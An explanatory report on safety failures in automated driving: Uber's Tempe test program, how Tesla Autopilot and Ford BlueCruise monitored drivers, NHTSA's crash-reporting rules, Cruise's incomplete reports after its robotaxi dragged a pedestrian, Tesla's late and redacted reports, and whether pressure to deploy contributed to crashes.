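Uber's ban on phones was sensible, but Uber mostly did not enforce it. Some evidence suggests that bans work, and that they work best when enforced. The NTSB report on the Mountain View crash cites a 2018 comparison of company fleets by the Network of Employers for Traffic Safety. Companies that banned phones had fewer crashes, and those that also disabled the phones had fewer still. Companies that checked phone records after every crash did better than those that checked only sometimes. Strict companies may be safer for other reasons too, so the comparison does not prove that the bans caused the difference.

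Even a well-enforced phone ban removes only one possible distraction for an idle driver. The Tesla driver who died in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019 was neither talking nor texting on his phone, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a 2024 crash in San Antonio, Texas, in which a driver using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system was distracted by the car's built-in screen. Drivers can also daydream. Banning phones doesn't address the cause of the inattention, which is that the task gives a person almost nothing to do.

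### What the Tesla crashes add

Tesla's customers had no supervisor, so the car had to check whether they were paying attention. Autopilot did this by measuring torque, the small turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it gave a visual warning and then an audible one.

The NTSB compared four Autopilot crashes. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) provides the steering-wheel data for the first, near Williston, Florida, and Fortune reported the data for the Culver City crash.

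| Crash | Steering-wheel record | State of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | Hands detected for 25 seconds of 37 minutes on Autopilot | Inattentive, reason unknown |
| Culver City, California, 2018 | Hands detected for 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes 48 seconds | Distracted |
| Mountain View, California, 2018 | Torque detected for 57% of the last minute | Probably playing a phone game |
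| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | No torque detected in the last 7.7 seconds | Inattentive, not calling or texting |

The Mountain View crash best shows why torque is a bad measure of engagement. For more than half of the last minute before impact, the system registered the driver's hands on the wheel, while his attention was probably on a game. Tesla told investigators that the system also sometimes misses hands that are on the wheel, if the touch is light. The NTSB had already called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement in 2017, because driving is mainly visual and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking.

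The warnings also came too late. At the time of the Mountain View crash, a driver could go up to three minutes without touching the wheel in some highway conditions. Tesla later shortened the intervals, but in early 2020 they were still 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. United Nations rules used in Europe required a first warning within 15 seconds. According to the NTSB report, NHTSA had found that in most crashes drivers have less than three seconds to see the danger and react. Timers this long can't rescue a driver in those final moments, and at best might discourage the habit of letting go of the wheel.

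In Delray Beach there was no time even for that, because the driver had switched on Autopilot's steering only 9.9 seconds before his car hit a truck crossing the road. His wife had described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. The board attributed his inattention to overreliance on the automation, as it had in Williston. He had used Autopilot so briefly that morning that any overreliance must have come from earlier trips. The evidence for it is weaker than in Williston, where the car had recorded more than half an hour of hands-off driving.

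### Autopilot on the wrong roads

Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The software did not enforce this limit and worked wherever it could detect adequate lane markings, including on the highway near Williston, where a truck turned across the Tesla's path. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying the system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver far too much leeway.

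After Williston, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It noted that Tesla's cars already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road they were on. Less than three years later, the Delray Beach driver died in much the same way, on a road that 34 side roads and driveways joined within five miles.

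Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a driver assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it. It told the NTSB that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads alike "as long as the driver remains attentive and ready to take control". This argument is coherent and matches the legal division of responsibility, but its weakness is that it depends on drivers paying attention. All four investigations had found inattentive drivers, and the board replied that a system that relied on their attention was "designed to fail because of the foreseeable misuse of the system".

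Four crashes are too few to show how common such misuse was, and they don't include the drivers who watched the road and avoided a collision. NHTSA's later review of hundreds of crashes is better evidence that the problem was widespread.

The NTSB had pointed to cameras that watch the driver's face as a more promising approach than torque sensors. They are better, but they still do not measure attention itself. Ford's BlueCruise used one, and the board found that a brief glance at the road was enough to reset its distraction timer. The camera also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in front of it. In a 2024 crash in Philadelphia that killed two people, that limitation would have allowed the driver to use a phone without setting off an alert.

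### Who was to blame?

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. That order may not rank fault, because the board's wording varies from crash to crash. Its statement of probable cause for Mountain View lists Autopilot's steering ahead of the driver's failure to respond, while the one for Tempe omits the software's errors. The NTSB looked furthest beyond the driver in its Delray Beach finding, which lists both Tesla's design and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking carmakers' safeguards as contributing factors. NHTSA had closed its defect investigation into the Williston crash without ordering a remedy, while stating that this was not a finding by NHTSA that no defect existed.

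The safety driver in the Tempe crash faced a criminal charge, but Uber did not. The local prosecutor's office had a possible conflict of interest, so the Yavapai County Attorney's office reviewed the case against Uber and announced in March 2019, with little explanation, that it saw no basis for criminal liability. The NTSB's findings on Uber's safety culture came out eight months later. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

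The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares it to the human operator of an automated system, who protects the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on operator error and paid less attention to the systems that had confused the operators.

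Much of the Tempe crash fits this pattern. Uber chose to suppress the car's braking, give the safety driver no early alert, remove the second person from the car, and leave most of the cabin video unwatched. The safety driver made none of these decisions, but she was the only one charged.

An obvious reply is that the Tempe driver had more control than the staff at Three Mile Island, who were trying to understand a plant that gave them misleading readings. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view and training for this very hazard, and she had started playing a television show before she left the depot. In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, stressed that she knew the phone rule. There were similar replies in the Tesla cases. The trade site Electrek (2020) objected to parts of the board's framing, noting that Tesla tells drivers to keep their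 hands on the wheel, though it agreed that overreliance was probably a factor. ABC News reported that after the Williston crash, the dead man's relatives said they did not blame the car.

The reply rebuts the claim that the Tempe driver was merely a scapegoat. Complacency explains why watching a show seemed safe to her, but it does not mean that she had no choice. The reply does much less to excuse Uber, because the driver and the company can both be at fault. Landsberg also called the company complacent, writing that things had been going so well that Uber decided it could do without the second person. That is his interpretation, and Uber described its motive differently, but the comparison is fair because both the driver and her employer relaxed their checks on a system that had not yet killed anyone.

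The company's share of the responsibility matters more for preventing the next crash. Uber could have replaced this driver and kept nearly all of the risk, as the 18 earlier violations suggest. The NTSB accordingly addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. In its letter to Arizona's governor (NTSB, 2019), it asked the state to require developers to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing. Prosecutors have continued to focus on the driver. The driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash faced charges of homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case still had no trial date.

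## What did companies leave out when they reported crashes?

After a crash, the company that built the car usually has the best record of what happened, and regulators start from its account. The company can omit something important, report late, black out passages in the public version, or fail to correct a report it later knows is incomplete. Delays and redactions are fairly easy to spot, because anyone can compare two dates or see a blank. Omissions are harder to spot because the report looks complete to a reader with no other evidence, and nobody asks for a correction until someone notices the gap. Cruise left out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and took a month to correct them. The complaints about Tesla mostly concern delay and redaction.

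### What companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order applies to companies the agency lists, including carmakers, truck makers, robotaxi operators and software suppliers. Cruise's reports came under the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). According to the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to file an update after ten days. Both periods began when the company received notice of the crash, in any form and from any source, even if it hadn't verified the information.

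The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes in which the automation was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report a crash quickly if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving systems, they must also do so if a vehicle is towed. Operators of those systems must report less serious crashes monthly.

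| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
| Ten-day update | Always required | Abolished |
| Later updates | Monthly, if there is important new information | Monthly, if the new information concerns one of nine fields |
| Driver assistance crash whose only serious result is a towed vehicle | Reportable | Not reportable |
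| Minor crash of an automated car | Reportable after any property damage | Exempt if another vehicle hits the car and does $1,000 of damage or less |

The nine fields are the vehicle's identification number, whether the automation was on, how the company learned of the crash, the worst injury alleged, damage to the car, its movement before the crash, airbag deployment, what data exist, and a written narrative. None of the first eight covers what the car did after the impact, so a company would have to use the narrative to report something like the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian.

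Companies may ask NHTSA to keep only three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA reasons that the rest is widely available from police records. In the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential. NHTSA still receives the full text, so redaction hides information only from the public and other companies. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

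The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the 2025 amendment "significantly eases" some duties but keeps the order's structure. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA said the changes reduced burdens and made its data collection more efficient. It still called the reports a primary source of information about possible defects.

A five-day deadline gives companies time to check their facts, but lack of time was not Cruise's problem. It filed its first report about eleven hours after an engineer told colleagues about the dragging. The ten-day update, now abolished, made companies look at their reports again, although this made no difference at Cruise.

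### What Cruise knew before it met the regulators

Contractors were the first to see signs of the dragging. Cruise's support staff reached the scene within 15 minutes, and one of them took more than 100 photographs and videos. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed, he saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. He was told to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the images in the usual chat channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 am. A remote assistance worker in Arizona had seen the car pulling over after the impact, but Cruise did not interview the remote staff until 10 and 12 October.

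Cruise's managers were working from a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. The first news stories blamed the robotaxi, and neither they nor the fire department's statement mentioned the Nissan. The managers set out to correct this. Just after midnight, the communications team wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the robotaxi had come to a complete stop right after hitting her, which the team did not yet know was false.

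A 45-second video with nine camera views, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 am. Cruise's system alerted staff only at 6:28 am, once all the car's other data had uploaded. An engineer worked it out sooner from technical data held by the remote assistance centre. These were the main events of 3 October:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:45 am | The engineer posts in the crisis chat channel, where 77 employees are present, that the car may have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath |
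| 6:00 am | A crisis meeting of more than 100 people discusses the dragging |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to change the press statement |
| 10:30 am | Cruise briefs NHTSA |
| 11:30 am | Cruise briefs the DMV |
| 12:05 and 12:40 pm | Engineers show the crisis team and senior leaders a chart of the car's second movement |
| About 12:30 pm | Cruise telephones the Public Utilities Commission |
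| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 pm | Cruise files its written report with NHTSA |
| 3:30 pm | Cruise briefs San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials |

Quinn Emanuel counted 109 people at the two early meetings, plus others in five conference rooms. Cruise's staff did not bring up the dragging themselves in any of the day's briefings.

### A video in place of an explanation

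Cruise's usual practice was to show regulators a video of an incident and then answer questions. Staff told the lawyers that the video would "speak for itself". Before the NHTSA briefing, the team chose the full video over the 14-second one because they did not want the agency to accuse them of hiding anything. They also expected questions about the dragging. According to notes of the preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain why the car had moved. But the team planned to explain this only if NHTSA asked.

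The same engineer who had posted at 3:45 am played the video from his home computer, and his connection kept failing, so the picture froze or went blank. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. An NHTSA official asked whether remote staff and the car's sensors could detect that a pedestrian was trapped, and the engineer said yes. Then either he or the official remarked that the last thing anyone would want was for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but NHTSA's staff could easily have concluded that the car had not moved again. Nobody from Cruise corrected that impression. Afterwards one of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

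The DMV briefing an hour later went much the same way, except that the two sides still disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Nearly all of the Cruise staff who were there said they had shown the full video, but one shared the DMV's recollection. When Cruise showed the DMV a different compilation on 13 October, an official reportedly objected that it was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera one. That is slight evidence that Cruise had at least begun to play the full video on 3 October, though it comes from Cruise's own staff. Quinn Emanuel pointed out that the dispute hardly matters, because nobody told the DMV in words about the dragging.

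The connection worked at the afternoon briefing for city officials, who asked to see the video again, perhaps half a dozen times. They also asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said it was. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The video showed that movement clearly enough if it played to the end and people were watching, but several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials had looked away in shock.

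Some of Cruise's presenters were unaware of the dragging. The chief legal officer, who attended the DMV briefing in person with the agency's director, said he did not know about it when he went in. But ignorance can't fully explain why Cruise didn't mention the dragging in the NHTSA and DMV briefings. The engineer who had discovered it played the video in both, and the deputy general counsel who had called it the biggest issue also attended both.

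Two interviewees reported hearing that a Cruise employee in the DMV briefing was relieved afterwards and said the company had "dodged a bullet". This evidence is second-hand and doesn't prove that anyone planned to withhold information, but it suggests that someone understood what the DMV had missed and didn't tell the agency.

### What the written reports left out

NHTSA asked companies to describe "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know the car had dragged the pedestrian. He sent the draft to two lawyers and the communications director for approval. They changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, and removed a line saying that the car was undamaged. Nobody raised the dragging, although both lawyers knew about it by the time Cruise filed the report.

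Some Cruise employees later argued that the narrative needed to cover only the collision, because the report's purpose was to tell NHTSA that a crash had happened. Quinn Emanuel rejected this reading, as did the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system and was on holiday at the time. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the form's wording.

The ten-day report stayed incomplete because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues in a chat whether there were any updates on the incident, and on the pedestrian's condition in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he was answering both questions, found nothing new in the incident database, and told NHTSA that there were no updates. No lawyer saw the report before it was sent. Cruise's rules required the paralegal to get approval to change the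 narrative but not to keep it the same, so repeating an incomplete report took less effort than correcting it.

Cruise corrected the report on 3 November, ten days after the DMV suspended its permit. General Motors had pressed for the change, and the chief legal officer, who had not reviewed the first two reports, told staff to make it. One lawyer still thought it unnecessary because the same facts would appear in Cruise's recall notice. Cruise added that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

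Cruise's 19 October response to the Public Utilities Commission contained a subtler omission. The written summary said that the car had pulled out of its lane before its final stop, but not that a woman was underneath it, so the manoeuvre would have seemed routine to anyone who read only the summary. The commission could have learned about her from the full video, which Cruise attached.

Cruise told the public less than it told any regulator. On the morning of 3 October, senior leaders decided that editing the press statement would hurt their credibility, and a communications manager later wrote that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press. Companies may well owe regulators more detail than reporters, but Cruise's staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped at once, even though senior members of the communications team knew it had not. CNBC,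 ABC News and others published versions of the claim. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a Forbes article on 6 October, based on information from a city politician.

### Why so many people knew and so few spoke

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm has good evidence for each, since much of it is messages that employees wrote at the time, but how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

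The firm put the most emphasis on Cruise's fixation on the press. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege". The government affairs team had written its first summary of the crash at 12:24 am, before anyone in the team knew about the dragging, and the summary stopped at the collision. Later accounts also left out the dragging, including the summary that the head of government affairs emailed to the DMV's director at 8:28 am and the approved talking points that an employee used on a call to the Public Utilities Commission four hours later. The early correction was justified, because the Nissan had hit the woman first. But it gave Cruise's staff an account in which someone else was at fault, and they had little reason to revisit it.

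Cruise's crisis response involved too many people, and nobody was clearly in charge. More than 200 employees joined and left the chat channel that night and the next day. Cruise had a written plan that assigned roles for severe incidents, but one interviewee said staff abandoned it because it involved too much manual work. Employees who attended the morning briefings did not brief the colleagues who met city officials in the afternoon. The chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash. If the team had stayed together for one more day and compared the briefings, somebody might have noticed that only one set of officials had asked about the dragging.

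Cruise's leaders did not learn in time what the contractors knew. The company had collected the evidence within hours but had not made anyone responsible for studying it. More than 100 employees opened the incident database on or after 3 October, but its records do not show who looked at the photographs.

The hostility towards regulators was clearest in the weeks that followed. When NHTSA told Cruise it would open an investigation, staff prepared talking points that questioned the agency's motives. An NHTSA official replied that Cruise had not mentioned the car's second movement in the first briefing. On 10 October the DMV asked for a longer video with all nine camera views. Cruise's lawyers and government affairs staff debated what to hand over, then showed the DMV a six-camera compilation that lacked the low front views, where the second movement was clearest. They uploaded the full video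 only after officials insisted. Technical problems partly explained the six-camera version, but by then the DMV had good grounds for suspicion.

Cruise had left details out of other crash reports too. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a September 2024 settlement, the company said it had reviewed its earlier reports and amended four of them to add necessary details. Quinn Emanuel's account of a chaotic night cannot explain those four omissions. They fit better with the narrow view of reporting that Cruise's lawyers had defended internally as their "usual practice".

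Quinn Emanuel recommended a small regulatory team reporting to the chief executive, and a smaller crisis team that would stay in place until the crisis was over. It wanted Cruise to employ trained investigators to gather the facts quickly. It also advised that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer should approve every crash report, and that Cruise should amend reports as it learned more.

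These proposals closely match the documented failures, but the approval rule is weaker than it looks because two lawyers who knew about the dragging had already seen the first report. Another signature would help only if the signer had to confirm that the report included every important fact the company knew. Adding an engineer would help more, because Cruise's engineers kept raising the second movement.

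### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city officials on the same day. A company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have done that, and the DMV did learn of it from another agency.

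Ten months later, Cruise admitted a federal crime. It was charged with providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise accepted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company keeps to certain terms.

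These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The law firm looked at a month of meetings, messages and reports, while the charge is based on one written report and Cruise's failure to correct it. The prosecutors attributed the broken video to technical difficulties and did not allege that Cruise had sabotaged the briefing. Evidence that "does not establish" an intent to mislead also does not rule one out. And the charge is worded broadly, because somebody who wanted to steer NHTSA's attention towards the Nissan might intend to influence an investigation without planning to conceal anything.

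Accounts of the omission from the written report still conflict. Quinn Emanuel attributed it to misunderstanding and poor supervision, but Cruise later accepted that it involved criminal intent. Neither account settles the question. Cruise paid for Quinn Emanuel's investigation, and it accepted criminal intent in a deal that avoided a trial, so no court tested the evidence. The prosecutors' announcement does not identify an employee who had the intent or describe a message that shows it. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the results, so Quinn Emanuel's report, which found no proof of intent, helped Cruise get lenient terms on a charge that alleges intent.

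The report was certainly incomplete, and people who knew this did not correct it. Cruise has legally accepted that it acted with intent. There is little public evidence that Cruise planned to keep the dragging from NHTSA, because the agency had the full video about an hour before the written report arrived. The evidence that Cruise deliberately kept the dragging from the press is much stronger, because its leaders discussed whether to disclose it and decided not to.

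### What the omissions cost Cruise

| Authority | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended driverless operation; testing with safety drivers could continue |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Civil penalty of $1.5 million; supervision for two years, with an optional third |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | Fine of $500,000; three-year agreement with annual reports |

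The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permit because of the car's behaviour and because Cruise's silence had made it harder for the agency to judge whether the cars were safe. It's impossible to tell whether the DMV would have done so for the car's behaviour alone.

The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission told it to explain why it should not pay the higher sum. According to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024), the commission turned down a request from San Francisco's transport agency for an independent investigation and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report instead.

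NHTSA announced that it had also required Cruise to produce a plan for better reporting, and the Products Liability Law Reporter noted that NHTSA and Cruise would meet every quarter. The prosecutors' terms included a safety compliance programme, and the government could revive the charge if Cruise broke those terms. Cruise's president promised to comply and spoke of new leadership and transparency, according to another Claims Journal (2024) report.

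The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid nearly four times as much, $8 million, to settle with the injured woman, according to SFist. The suspension of its right to run driverless cars in California was far more serious than any of the fines, because it stopped the service that the company existed to provide. A developer that considered only the fines could underestimate the risk of filing an incomplete report, because a regulator with power over its permit can also stop it from operating.

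### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, known as AQ25002, in August 2025 after finding many reports of crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent on 25 September, lists about 120 of them. The agency wrote that such reports were critical to its search for defects. If a fault is causing crashes, a report that arrives months late leaves cars with that fault on the road for longer.

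Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. According to the letters, NHTSA understood that some of Tesla's data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended, and that Tesla had then searched the older data and reported what it found. Faulty communication modules in some cars may also have kept crash data from reaching the company.

A long gap between a crash and a report does not by itself break the rules, since the deadline runs from the day the company receives notice. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash. The answer may depend on which of the two technical explanations applies. If a car never sent its data, Tesla may not have known about the crash. If the data reached Tesla's computers but its software failed to flag it, Tesla arguably did have notice, because the order counts information received "in any form",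 including vehicle reports. If unexamined data did not count as notice, a company would have a reason to avoid checking its data, since that would delay the deadline.

In its September letter, NHTSA also said it had received allegations that Tesla had not reported some crashes that customers had told it about, in which Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving software was switched on. It asked Tesla for a list of these crashes. NHTSA's revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 10 October, instead asked Tesla to explain how it handled complaints and lawsuits that its own data did not support, and why it had not reported one named crash that killed four people. The deadline moved from 6 to 21 November.

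In these letters, NHTSA asks questions but does not find that Tesla broke the order. The delays are well documented because the dates come from Tesla's own reports. Only Tesla's account supports the stated cause, and NHTSA asked for records of system failures going back to August 2021 so that it could check. Cruise's staff knew the fact missing from their report when they filed it, whereas Tesla says its systems had failed to find the crashes.

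### Tesla's blacked-out narratives

Even a prompt and complete crash report can tell the public very little if the company keeps parts of it confidential. Waymo published the narratives in its crash reports, but Tesla was still claiming confidentiality for its robotaxi narratives in early 2026. NHTSA's public data therefore showed that a Tesla robotaxi had crashed, and some basic facts about the crash, but not Tesla's description of how it happened.

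When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for withheld crash data, Tesla told the court in 2025 that rivals could use the information to judge how well each version of its software performed. That is a plausible reason to withhold version numbers, which NHTSA allows companies to claim as confidential, but a much less convincing reason to withhold a whole crash narrative. A witness or a police officer could write down where a car was, what it hit and whether it stopped, and NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims "narrowly tailored". Waymo's practice also suggests that a robotaxi company can publish such accounts and stay in business.

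Redaction is less dangerous than omission because the regulator can still act on the full text. But nobody else can check the regulator's work or compare companies. Outsiders have been useful before, as when a journalist was the first to make the Cruise dragging public.

### The crash record in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The Standing General Order did not yet exist, so the dispute over the crash data arose in a civil lawsuit.

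The lawsuit depended partly on a file that the car created at the moment of the crash. Within minutes, the car sent the file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered traces of the file from the car's computer, and these showed that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyers admitted that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

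In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million in damages. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed evidence. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account only because the car's computer had survived and an expert could examine it independently. If the only copy of the record had been on Tesla's servers, they would have had to take the company's word that the record did not exist.

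## Did pressure to deploy cause the crashes?

No official investigation has concluded that pressure to deploy caused the Uber and Cruise crashes. Both companies were trying to put more automated cars on the road when their cars hit pedestrians, and many critics blamed haste. If the critics were right, AI companies that compete to release models have reason to worry. The NTSB found that Uber managed safety badly but did not name a deadline as the reason. The two firms that Cruise hired did not examine whether haste played a part. Most of the evidence of hurry comes from leaked documents and from employees who spoke to reporters.

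### What the NTSB established about Uber

At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe.

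The unit had a technical team for system safety, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. It had no team for operational safety, which covers how people use the cars on the road. Leaving one safety driver alone in a test car was an operational safety decision.

The NTSB measured Uber against a safety management system, a formal programme for controlling risk that the Federal Aviation Administration promotes and other transport industries have adopted. A ban on phones illustrates how its four parts fit together. Safety policy sets the rule and makes someone responsible for it. Risk management considers what could happen if a driver breaks the rule, and adds another safeguard, such as a second person in the car. Assurance means checking the cabin video to find out whether drivers obey. Promotion includes the training that explains why the rule exists. The board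 found failings in all four parts:

| Part | Purpose | Finding on Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets methods, procedures and responsibilities | No corporate safety plan; some rules applied only sporadically |
| Safety risk management | Decides whether new or different safeguards are needed | Not comprehensive; too little safety redundancy for public roads |
| Safety assurance | Checks that safeguards work and looks for new risks | Sporadic; poor oversight of safety drivers, although the cars had cameras |
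| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates about safety | Not always effective; staff did not individually acknowledge policies |

Findings about safety culture can be circular when investigators infer a poor culture from a failure and then name the culture as its cause. The board's evidence on drug testing avoids this problem because the board ruled out drugs as a factor in the driver's conduct. Uber's rules called for tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but the company gave no pre-employment test to anyone who started after May 2017 and never tested the Tempe driver. This suggests that Uber was lax about its rules in general, not only those on phones.

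The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closest to explaining why when he blamed the decisions of an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according to CollisionWeek. He did not say in that remark what came first. Vice chairman Landsberg blamed complacency, which can develop without a deadline.

### The warning five days before the crash

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, emailed seven of the company's executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit. The Information published the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the safety driver or the technology. He complained that Uber rarely dismissed drivers for repeated infractions and that several drivers seemed poorly trained.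 According to Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry*, he also asked Uber to go back to two people in each car. Packt reported that Miller had urged Uber to investigate a near-crash in November 2017 and was told that such incidents happened all the time.

Uber's leaders almost certainly received this warning. Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that The Information had checked Miller's claims with current and former employees. Uber said its safety review had included the information in the email.

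Miller's figures are harder to assess. He wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", or about 14 times, and that Uber's cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles. The fleet drove about two million test miles in the six months before the crash, so that rate implies about 22 collisions a month. These monthly figures are similar in size, but the NTSB listed only 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, or about two a month. The NTSB counted only events in autonomous mode, and Miller may have included damage that happened while people were driving.

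It is also unclear how closely he worked with the car tests. The Information placed him in the testing-operations group, while *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) called him the head of self-driving truck operations. He left Uber the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), and may have had a grievance. Still, his complaints about safety drivers match what the NTSB later found. The passages quoted in the press are about careless driving and weak discipline, so they are poor evidence that a deadline was the cause.

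### Uber's targets and the chief executive's ride

The New York Times found better evidence of a deadline. Its reporters obtained about 100 pages of Uber documents and spoke to two people familiar with the Arizona operation. Autofile (2018), summarising their report, described "mounting pressure" to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver. According to Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles between interventions in California, and General Motors more than 1,200.

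That comparison may exaggerate how far behind Uber was. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* noted that the figures published by Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, left out thousands of routine handovers to the driver. Even so, Uber was clearly behind and had a motive to hurry.

Uber also had a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had reportedly considered closing the self-driving unit and was due to ride in one of its cars in April 2018. A November 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and accounts from seven current and former employees, linked the planned ride to changes in the car's braking. In November 2017, the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were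 turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

The engineers gave safety as their reason, although the timing suggests that pressure to deploy may have played a part. They argued in their email that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous if the safety driver did not take over in time and other motorists were not paying attention. Uber later described a similar concern about false alarms to the NTSB. According to BuzzFeed News, Uber was also tracking miles without a "bad experience" well before anyone planned Khosrowshahi's ride.

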